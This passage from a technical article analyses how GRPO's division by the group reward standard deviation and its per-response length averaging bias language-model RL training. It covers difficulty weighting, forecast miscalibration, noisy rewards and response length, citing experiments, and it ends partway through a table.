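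If both versions used the same learning rate, part of GRPO's lead on the hardest prompts in this simulation (0.99 against 0.88) comes from its larger steps rather than from its different balance between prompts. But the division also speeds up hard prompts relative to others. In a one-parameter policy, raising a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 17 times as long as raising one from 0.2 to 0.5 without the division, and 6.6 times as long with the division and very large groups. These ratios do not depend on the learning rate.

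However, the simulation does not train a language model, and it gives each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one prompt cannot affect another. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters, and practice on problems of medium difficulty may be the fastest way to improve on hard ones, a possibility the simulation cannot test.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to easy prompts. A prompt with seven correct responses out of eight has the same update factor as one with a single correct response, and its only wrong response gets an advantage of −2.65. As training raises success rates, more of the prompts with extreme success rates are easy ones, so more of the extra weight goes to removing rare mistakes. This may be worthwhile if reliability matters, but it doesn't teach the model to solve hard problems.

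### Arguments for the division

One argument for the division is that it puts all prompts on the same reward scale. Suppose a reward model's scores vary by 4 points between responses to one prompt and by 0.4 points between responses to another. Without the division, the first prompt has ten times the influence on the update. The division removes this difference, which is useful if it is an accident of the reward model. But if the responses to the second prompt really are nearly equal in quality, the division turns small differences into large advantages. Rewards of 1 and 0 are already on the same scale for every prompt, so this argument applies mainly to reward models and graded scores.

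Lambert argues that rare successes may be especially useful. Thrampoulidis and colleagues add that the arcsine of the square root is a classical transformation that makes the noise in a measured success rate almost independent of the true rate. With 64 attempts, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.063 if the true rate is 0.5, and 0.027 if it is 0.05. On the scale of 2 arcsin(√p), both become about 0.125. GRPO's objective uses this scale, so it weights an improvement in proportion to how clearly the improvement would stand out from sampling noise. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this makes training more stable.

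The most developed defence treats the division as a rule for choosing the step size. An update follows the slope at the current parameters, so a long step can overshoot if the slope changes quickly. Curvature measures how quickly it changes, and a standard rule makes the step size inversely proportional to a bound on the curvature. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove such a bound for a simplified policy that scores every possible answer with fixed features. The curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most

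4X² × p(1 − p)

where X measures the size of the features. The success rate of a very easy or very hard prompt changes slowly with the parameters and its slope is nearly constant, so longer steps are safe.

This bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance p(1 − p) rather than the standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). But the bound has to hold along the whole step, and a long step can move the policy to where the variance is higher. Ge and colleagues bound the curvature by 2.5X² × √(p(1 − p)) within a distance of √(p(1 − p))/X from the current parameters. Dividing by the standard deviation matches this second bound.

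They use this to derive a better guaranteed rate of convergence for GRPO than for the undivided update, provided that the average standard deviation within prompts is below 0.4, the value at a success rate of 0.2 or 0.8. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell below 0.4 early and ended at about 0.19. A better guarantee does not prove faster training, because both methods may converge faster than their guarantees.

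The guarantee is for the plain success rate, so if it applied to language models, dividing would help training reach the undivided objective sooner, and the difficulty bias would do no harm. But the proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct response to each question, and perpendicular gradients for different prompts. The last assumption rules out the conflict between prompts that the difficulty-bias argument depends on. An update on one prompt then does not affect any other, so extra weight for hard prompts does not hurt the rest.

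Ge and colleagues tested parts of this theory while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found a correlation of 0.41 between their proxy for curvature and the reward variance at the same point in training, as expected from the bound. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the gradients of different prompts were nearly perpendicular at the start of training but became increasingly coupled.

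IS-GRPO is a proposed variant whose guarantee does not require perpendicular gradients. It samples each prompt with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards and divides its advantages by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel in the expected update, which points along the gradient of the unweighted average success rate. This removes the difficulty bias while keeping the adaptive step size. IS-GRPO also avoids wasting responses on prompts that the model always solves. In practice, it uses a running estimate of each prompt's standard deviation, so the cancellation is only approximate.

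### Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation

A simple compromise is to subtract each group's mean and then divide all the centred rewards in the batch by a single batch-wide standard deviation. REINFORCE++ and Xu and Ding's SPO both use batch-wide normalization. Every prompt in the batch has the same divisor, so the prompts keep the same relative weights they would have without the division, and the objective remains the plain success rate.

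The divisor still changes from batch to batch. If half the groups are mixed and their average variance is 0.2, the standard deviation of the centred rewards across the batch is 0.32. If only a tenth are mixed, it is 0.14, and the same centred reward produces an advantage 2.2 times as large. Batch-wide division therefore counteracts the way updates shrink as the model solves more prompts. Adam has a similar effect, so the two may overlap.

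A batch-wide divisor preserves differences in reward scale between prompts, which a separate divisor for each group would remove. If a reward model's scores vary ten times as widely on one prompt as on another, the first prompt keeps ten times the influence on the update.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ge and colleagues got higher training accuracy when they divided by each prompt's standard deviation than when they divided by the whole batch's or didn't divide at all. The three versions were indistinguishable with a 7-billion-parameter model on a training set it had largely solved.

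### Dividing by the group's mean, and other weights

The divisor can also give hard prompts more weight than easy ones. The table compares four divisors for groups of eight and gives the function of p that training with each one maximizes when groups are very large.

| Centred reward divided by | Factor, 1 of 8 correct | Factor, 4 of 8 | Factor, 7 of 8 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | p |
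| Standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 arcsin(√p) |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | log p |
| Variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | log(p/(1 − p)) |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one correct response in eight, the correct response gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong one gets −1. With seven correct, each correct response gets 0.14 and the wrong one still gets −1. The update factor is 1 − q, so hard prompts have the largest factor, unlike in GRPO.

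The objective is log p because ∇p/p is the gradient of log p. Pretraining also maximizes the logarithm of a probability, that of the next token in a text. The paper argues that developers would use this maximum-likelihood objective here too if they could differentiate it directly, and that ordinary reinforcement learning is an approximation to it. The argument rests on the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

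In the series for log p, the term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the plain success rate, up to a constant. MaxRL with G responses per prompt keeps the first G − 1 terms, so larger groups bring its objective closer to log p. With groups of eight, MaxRL's weight on ∇p is 6.0 at a success rate of 0.05, 2.0 at 0.5 and 1.05 at 0.95. A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 therefore gets three times the weight of one at 0.5, compared with 1.33 times under GRPO.

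Davis and Recht doubt that the logarithm has a special justification, because they argue that log p is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if each prompt has a single correct response. The MaxRL paper avoids this difficulty for many mathematics problems by treating the final answer as the output and the reasoning as a hidden step towards it. Each problem then has one correct output, although many texts lead to it. The doubt remains for tasks such as open-ended programming, where many outputs are correct.

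MaxRL also needs rewards with a meaningful zero. If the rewards are 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, subtracting the group mean removes the extra 10 points, but the divisor still includes them, which shrinks the advantages to about a tenth or less of their proper size. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change their spread.

The MaxRL paper reports better results than GRPO and RLOO on all the models and tasks it tested. It also reports that MaxRL uses extra attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, but this figure assumes a perfect checker that recognizes a correct answer among the attempts. That setting favours MaxRL, because its objective is built from the chance that several attempts all fail and so rewards having at least one success.

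Thrampoulidis and colleagues generalize the choice by letting a developer pick any function F of the success rate p and multiply each centred reward by F′(q), where q is the share of correct responses in the group. In very large groups, training then optimizes F. For example, multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1 − q gives factors of 0.29, 0.25 and 0.04 for groups with one, four and seven correct responses out of eight. This keeps most of GRPO's weight on hard prompts and nearly removes its weight on easy ones. The corresponding objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)). Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that the developers of Kimi 1.5 achieved an equivalent weighting by drawing prompts in proportion to their failure rate. In small groups q is a noisy estimate of p, so the objective that training optimizes can differ noticeably from F.

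## Dividing by the standard deviation when outcomes or rewards are noisy

When every response is plainly right or wrong, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts but not which response to it is best. When chance affects the score, the division can also change which response is best. For example, it can push a model that has to state the probability of an uncertain event towards the wrong probability. When scores are graded and the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, the division enlarges the small differences between their scores, including those that are only scoring errors.

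### Forecasts of an uncertain event

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied a task in which the model predicts the probability f that an event will happen. The reward is log f if the event happens and log(1 − f) if it does not. In this section, p is the true probability of the event, not the success rate. The expected reward, p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f), is highest at f = p, so the model does best on average by giving the true probability. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

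The dataset records one outcome per question, so all G responses to a prompt share it. The group's mean reward depends on that outcome, but it is still a valid baseline because the outcome does not depend on which forecast the model wrote. The standard deviation also depends on the outcome, which is why dividing by it causes problems.

Suppose the forecasts in a group are close together, with mean m and standard deviation s. A forecast f then has approximately the following centred reward:

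- (f − m)/m if the event happens, in a group with standard deviation s/m
- −(f − m)/(1 − m) if it does not, in a group with standard deviation s/(1 − m)

Let z = (f − m)/s. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the first reward into z and the second into −z. The factors 1/m and 1/(1 − m), which made a confident mistake expensive, have cancelled. The expected advantage is

p × z − (1 − p) × z = (2p − 1) × z

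Without the division it is

((p − m) / (m(1 − m))) × (f − m)

The undivided version favours higher forecasts when m is below p and lower ones when m is above p, so it pulls the forecasts towards p. The divided version does not contain m, so it favours higher forecasts whenever p is above 0.5 and lower ones whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5, the expected push is zero.

For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model gives two forecasts, 0.89 and 0.91, both are too high, so training should favour the lower one. The table tracks the 0.91 forecast.

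| Advantage of the higher forecast | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.011 | −0.100 | −0.022 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

With two responses per prompt, the standardized rewards are +1 and −1 for any two different forecasts, so the factor 2p − 1 is exact. With larger groups it is approximate, and the approximation improves as the forecasts get closer together. The same factor applies to other smooth proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The drift ends only when every response gives the same forecast and the group stops contributing a gradient.

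Widely spread forecasts cause less distortion. If they cover the whole range evenly, the rewards have the same standard deviation for both outcomes, so dividing by it only rescales the update. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for p = 0.7 and found that the distortion appears once the policy has narrowed around the correct value and grows as the policy becomes more confident. A run can therefore approach the right probability and then overshoot it.

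### Calibration in the experiments

Bereket and Leskovec measured the miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the forecasts into 10 bins, took the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency of the event in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. An error of 0 means that events forecast at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. They also report accuracy, which counts a forecast as correct if it is on the right side of 0.5, and the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random case in which the event happened received a higher forecast than a random case in which it did not, counting ties as half.

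The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a positive answer. In place of a language model, it used a table of parameters that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of a CRISPR screen, a laboratory experiment that suppresses individual genes and measures the effect on cells. The model stated the probability that suppressing a given gene would strongly change a given pattern of gene activity. It was tested on genes that did not appear in training.

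| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO ended at 0.99 for every category with a true chance above 0.5 and at 0.01 for every category below it, as the formula predicts. The size of the error also matches the prediction. If the true chances are uniform between 0 and 1, those above 0.5 average 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average. Accuracy does not fall, because moving a forecast to the nearer extreme leaves it on the same side of 0.5. All four methods reached an accuracy of 0.75 on the synthetic data and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR task, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would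 not notice the failure.

Removing the division from GRPO and changing nothing else repaired the calibration, so the comparison isolates the division well. On the synthetic data, Bereket and Leskovec also varied the number of updates per batch and the clipping threshold, which limits how far an update can move the policy, but GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 every time. In the CRISPR experiment, they evaluated GRPO at the training step that was best for the other methods, although GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. An earlier checkpoint would probably have looked better, but the direction of training would have been the same.

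### More than two possible outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. Let q_k be the true chance of outcome k and σ_k the standard deviation of the policy's rewards if k occurs. They show that in large groups, the divided update locally aims at a different set of probabilities, proportional to

q_k / (σ_k + ε)

where ε is the small constant in the denominator. The target is correct only if the rewards vary equally whichever outcome occurs.

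With two outcomes and tightly clustered forecasts, this formula makes the odds of the target equal to the odds of the true chance multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true chance and the current forecast are both 0.7, the target is 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and it keeps moving towards 1 as the forecasts follow it.

With three or more outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always make the forecast overconfident. Suppose the true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards' standard deviation is twice as large when the first outcome occurs as when either of the others does. The target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter than the true distribution and wrongly ranks the second outcome as most likely. Ye and colleagues note that the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes.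 They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast real events. In their ablations, the division made the probability scores worse but largely didn't change how often the outcome rated most likely was correct, as in the CRISPR experiment.

A divisor shared by the whole batch largely avoids the problem, because the outcome of one event barely affects it.

### Near-ties and scoring errors

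Suppose a reward model scores three responses 3, 2 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.816, and the standardized rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 give exactly the same standardized rewards. If the reward model's scores are reliable only to within 0.1, the ranking in the second set is mostly arbitrary, yet it influences the update as much as the ranking in the first.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this by splitting each reward into a true value and an error. If the true values within a group have variance v and the errors have variance τ², the errors account for about τ²/(v + τ²) of the squared advantages. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, this share is 1 per cent if the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and 99 per cent if they have a standard deviation of 0.01. Without the division,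 the second group's squared advantages would be only 1 per cent as large as the first group's, so the errors would do little harm. The division makes the squared advantages equally large in both groups. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower bound on the noise in a prompt's gradient. The bound is proportional to the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the rewards.

More samples average out random errors, but many reward model errors are systematic, such as slightly higher scores for longer replies. When the responses to a prompt are otherwise equally good, dividing by the standard deviation gives these small score differences as much weight as real differences in quality get on other prompts. More samples then only make the push towards longer replies more consistent.

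The small constant ε does not prevent this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 analysis of training with corrupted rewards, reports that one implementation sets ε to 10⁻⁶. That value prevents division by zero and suppresses rounding errors in groups whose rewards should be identical, but the scores 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 have a standard deviation of 0.008, which is thousands of times larger. A much larger constant would also dampen near-ties. With ε = 0.1, the top advantage is 0.09 for these close scores and 1.09 for the scores 3, 2 and 1. However, the constant then has to suit the scale of the reward model, and as Davis and Recht showed, it also moves the objective towards the one without division.

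Training results partly agree with the analysis. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division improved performance when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact rewards of 1 and 0. Such rewards cannot produce near-ties, because any two different rewards are a full point apart.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows how this protection disappears with fractional rewards. In its experiments, models learn to recommend items, and the reward for an item is the share of surveyed people who named it. If one response in a group contains an item that 1 person in 40 named, and the other responses contain nothing that anyone named, the first response receives the same advantage as if all 40 people had named its item. One run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged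 after about 850 steps. But a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally in a run with a control on response length, and the division improved its results. The paper therefore treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

### Several rewards added together

Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the required format. They usually add these rewards and then normalize the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this erases differences between groups. If a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on both rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, although the better response passed both checks only in the second case.

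Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalizes the sum over the whole batch. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music notation into programs, uses GDPO because a reward component with a large variance can otherwise dominate the sum. *BalCapRL* (2026), which studies image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalization discards information about the trade-off between them.

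That information is worth keeping only if the sum doesn't express what the developer wants. Two responses with the same weighted total are equally good by the developer's own definition, and GDPO changes that definition. Suppose only the first of four responses passes check A, and only the second and third pass check B. The first three have equal totals, and ordinary GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.58. Before the batch-wide step, GDPO gives 0.73 to the first and 0.42 to the second and third, because passing the rarer check counts for more. In one example, the GDPO paper also wrongly predicts nonzero advantages. The first reward is 1, 1, 0 for three responses and the second is 0, 0, 1, so the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero.

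GDPO nevertheless did better than GRPO in most of the experiments. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They used groups of four responses and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
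| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

This is the strongest evidence for the division. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss of the format to unstable training, but it could also have happened because near-ties were not amplified without the division. The division multiplies all advantages within a group by the same number, so it changes the balance between groups but not the balance between format and correctness within a group. When the correctness scores in a group are nearly equal, most of the difference in reward comes from the format, and the division scales this small difference up to match those in other groups. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness dominate the batch. The format check is exact, so here the division amplified a small but reliable signal.

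Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights a developer assigns to different rewards. If all responses in a group are equally correct and differ only in a length reward with weight w, the differences in reward and their standard deviation are both proportional to w, so dividing one by the other removes it. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The cancellation can't be the full explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after standardizing, and changing them had almost as little effect there.

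Another experiment with several rewards supports removing the division. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence they write. The score should match the model's consistency, which the training code estimates by sampling more answers and checking how many agree with the sentence. The main reward is one minus the squared difference between the score and this estimate, averaged over sentences. Smaller rewards cover accuracy, factual calibration and format.

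With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the division raised the average faithfulness score from 0.72 to 0.78. A score of 1 means perfect agreement between stated and estimated confidence, and constant or random confidence would score 0.5. The untrained model scored 0.60, so the gain of 0.06 is substantial, but the paper reports one figure for each version and no measure of variation between runs. The 2p − 1 argument does not directly explain this result, because the main reward compares each sentence with its own estimated confidence rather than with a chance outcome shared by the group. Errors in those estimates are a more likely cause. The format rewards also had large weights in this experiment, so they could still influence training without the division.

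### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some developers reward a response for differing from the others in its group, to keep the model's answers varied. Subtracting the group mean then changes the objective even without the division, because each response affects the others' rewards and, as noted earlier, the baseline proof fails in that case.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where a response influences the rewards of the others in its group as well as its own. The gradient of the group's average reward counts both influences positively. A group baseline subtracts the others' rewards, so it gives the response's influence on them a weight of −1/(G − 1). Training then favours responses that lower the rewards of the rest of the group.

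In a group of two responses, a bonus for differing from each other adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels when the baseline is subtracted. A larger group of G responses retains a fraction (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of the bonus's proper weight, which is 1/3 for G = 4, 3/7 for G = 8, and always less than half.

Gao and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward encourages the model to match the real distribution of opinion in that country. The table gives the squared error on new questions, which was 0.197 before training.

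| Method | G = 2 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean subtracted | 0.491 | 0.181 |
| Group mean subtracted, then division | 0.508 | 0.207 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 |

With two responses per question, training with the group mean left the model worse than it was before training, because it nearly always gave the majority answer. Dividing by the standard deviation changed little, because it keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, and the shared bonus has already cancelled from that difference. In larger groups the division has an additional effect with no simple formula. In a test with four possible answers and a bonus for variety, it lowered the final probability of the best answer from 0.875 to about 0.69 at G = 4, but made almost no difference at G = 6. The stated reward is highest when that probability is 0.54, so at G = 4 the division happened to move the policy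 closer to the optimum.

Team-GRPO, the correction that Gao and colleagues propose, credits each response with its contribution to the group. It takes the group's total reward and subtracts G/(G − 1) times the total that the other responses would receive without it. This baseline does not depend on the credited response, so the independence condition holds again. When rewards are based on comparisons between pairs of responses, the baseline can be calculated from numbers the code has already computed. In a group of two, removing one response leaves the other with nothing to be compared with, so Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

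## Averaging the loss over response length

Even when every advantage is correct, the way the training code combines token losses can distort the update. The policy gradient weights every token of a response by the full advantage. The original GRPO loss divides a response's summed token loss by its number of tokens, so each token has less weight in a longer response.

In the earlier example of two equally wrong answers, an advantage of −1 becomes a weight of −0.01 on each token of the 100-token answer and −0.001 on each token of the 1,000-token answer, so the update discourages the long one less. If two answers of these lengths are right and have an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so the update favours the short one.

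Averaging the loss over response length in effect replaces the advantage A with A/T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. The baseline proof does not cover this division, because T depends on the response.

Dividing by length can even make some wrong answers more likely. Suppose that half the answers to a prompt are right and have 1,000 tokens each, and that the wrong answers are split evenly between 100 and 1,000 tokens. The advantages are +0.5 for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, which average to zero. After the division, the right answers have a weight of +0.0005, the short wrong ones −0.005 and the long wrong ones −0.0005, and the average is −0.0011. Because probabilities must add up to one, the effect on a response depends on its weight relative to this average. If an update changes each response's log-probability in proportion to that difference, the long wrong answers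 gain probability, because the short wrong ones bring the average below −0.0005. A language model follows this rule only roughly, since its responses share parameters.

### Four ways to add up token losses

The common rules differ only in a divisor D. For a group of G responses, the update is

(1/G) Σ_i (A_i / D) Σ_t ∇log π(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

where y_{i,t} is token t of response i. The table applies each rule to a group with two right answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The advantages are +1 and −1. The last column shows what happens to the short wrong answer if the long wrong answer grows to 3,000 tokens.

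| Rule | Divisor D | Token weight, short wrong answer | Token weight, long wrong answer | Short wrong answer, after the long one grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response (GRPO) | The response's own length | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.01 |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Mean response length, here 550 | −0.0018 | −0.0018 | −0.00095 |
| Fixed constant (Dr. GRPO) | For example, a limit of 4,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |
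| Plain sum | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Summing the loss over a response's tokens, without dividing by the response's length, matches the policy gradient. Dividing the sum by a fixed constant changes only its scale, which the learning rate can offset. Liu and colleagues suggest setting this constant to the maximum number of tokens the model may generate.

DAPO's token average removes the tenfold difference between the two wrong answers, but a response's length now affects the weight of the tokens in every response, including its own. When the long wrong answer grows from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the penalty on each of its tokens falls by nearly half, so a weaker form of the original bias remains.

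How much this matters depends on which tokens are averaged together, and descriptions of DAPO differ on that. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) gives a formula for DAPO that averages over the group of responses to one prompt, while *VL Norm* (2025) describes DAPO as averaging over the whole batch.

- **Average over the group.** If the answers to one prompt average 5,000 tokens and those to another 500, each token counts ten times less on the first prompt. Hard problems usually need longer answers, so this moves weight towards easy ones.
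- **Average over the batch.** All prompts share one divisor and keep the relative weights that they have in the policy gradient. With hundreds of responses in the batch, no single response changes the divisor much. The updates shrink as responses get longer during training, but the Adam optimizer offsets most of that.

Configuration files often identify these rules only by short labels. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training agents, uses "token-mean" for an average over all tokens in the batch and "seq-mean-token-sum" for the plain sum. A variant of the sum with "length normalization" could use a constant or a variable divisor, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether the loss is unbiased.

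### Arguments for dividing by length

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so summing the loss over tokens already treats each response as one outcome. Dividing by the length makes the probability of a long response harder to change than that of a short one. Lambert notes that averaging per response seems natural because developers care about outcomes rather than individual tokens, but the plain sum already accounts for this.

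A better reason to divide by length is to reduce noise. *VL Norm* reports that, without this division, the variance of a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, so a 1,000-token response contributes ten times as much variance as a 100-token response with a similar advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes Dr. GRPO as accepting noisier gradients in return for less bias.

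*VL Norm* proposes a length-dependent rule, which it describes as unbiased and as having the lowest variance. But when a response's weight depends on its length, the update is generally unbiased only if long and short responses have the same expected gradient. This is unlikely if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones.

### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH training set, with a verifiable reward of 1 or 0. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

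With both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also substantially shorter on the five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues claim that Dr. GRPO uses tokens more efficiently while maintaining reasoning performance, so the benefit was shorter answers rather than more accurate ones. They saw a similar difference in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra mathematical pretraining.

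Dr. GRPO removes both of GRPO's divisions at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the extra length. According to the algebra, length averaging should make wrong answers longer. But dividing by the standard deviation could also affect length, because it gives more weight to very hard prompts, where answers tend to be long. The same work reports 43.3 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO. That score does not separate the effects of the two divisions either, because it is compared with the scores of models that other groups trained using different recipes.

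### The same flaw in PPO code

PPO's formula sums over the tokens of a response without dividing by the response length. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO loss in five open-source projects (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five did divide by it. This mismatch between formula and code existed before GRPO was published.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that this length bias may have come from pretraining code. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides the loss by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by the length of each response, which varies. A run can therefore have this bias whether it uses PPO, RLOO or GRPO. Dividing by a constant instead of the response length removes it.

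The survey dates from March 2025, and defaults have changed since. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the token average as the default in verl.

### Experiments that change only the averaging

Several later experiments averaged the loss over all tokens instead of within each response, but kept the division by the standard deviation. Nohara and colleagues compared the two averages on two small models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging within each response made training unstable and left wrong answers much longer than right ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training was stable with either average.

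They attribute the contrast to how much response lengths vary within a group. In the first ten training steps, the standard deviation of length among responses to the same prompt was 110 per cent of the mean for the base model and 45 per cent for the distilled one. When lengths vary that widely, weights of 1/T differ greatly between responses. The instability of DRPO on the same base model supports this explanation, because DRPO has a different objective but also averages over each response's length.

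Other results fit the pattern. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which trains a model to write formal proofs with feedback from a verifier, reports that training collapsed when the loss was averaged per response but was stable when it was averaged over tokens. The model's responses were long and varied widely in length. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, found that averaging over tokens worked better for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while averaging per response worked better in most settings for the aligned version.

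Huang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and 500 training steps, and changed only the aggregation rule. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at the last step.

| Model and training set | Average per response | Token average | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
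| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The average per response, the rule with the clearest bias, beat the token average in three of the four settings. At the best checkpoint of each run, however, the token average was ahead in three settings, and the two rules were at most 1.3 points apart. Huang and colleagues conclude that the token average suits the 7-billion-parameter model, whose responses vary more in length, and that the average per response suits the smaller model. With only two models and such small gaps, this conclusion is plausible but not established.

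Their own method, Balanced Aggregation, averages over the tokens of the right answers and of the wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. This is meant to remove what they call a bias in the token average, which gives more total weight to the set with more tokens. If the wrong answers have twice as many tokens in total as the right ones, the token average gives their mean token gradient twice as much weight.

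But the plain sum has the same property and is the policy gradient, so Balanced Aggregation moves away from the gradient of the success rate. It may still train better, and it had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the training loss drifts far above zero when it is averaged over tokens. This follows from the arithmetic and does not by itself indicate a faulty gradient. If two correct answers have 500 tokens each and an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers have 1,000 tokens each and an advantage of −1, the average advantage per token is −1/3. The reported loss is therefore +1/3 before the policy has changed.

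*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared averaging the loss per response, within each prompt's group of responses, and over all tokens in the batch. Averaging within the group gave the highest asymptotic performance, the level that accuracy approaches as training continues. It outperformed the batch-wide average, which is closest to the policy gradient. The paper also compared three choices of advantage normalization, including one without division by the standard deviation, and they performed about equally well.

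### Whether the bias makes all responses longer

The algebra implies longer wrong answers and shorter right ones, but it implies less about the average length of all responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on GRPO is small because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance.

For example, suppose the success rate is 0.1 and right and wrong answers are equally likely to have 100 or 1,000 tokens.

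| Answer | Share of all answers | Advantage / length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 5% | +0.009 | +0.00045 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 45% | −0.001 | −0.00045 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 5% | +0.0009 | +0.000045 |
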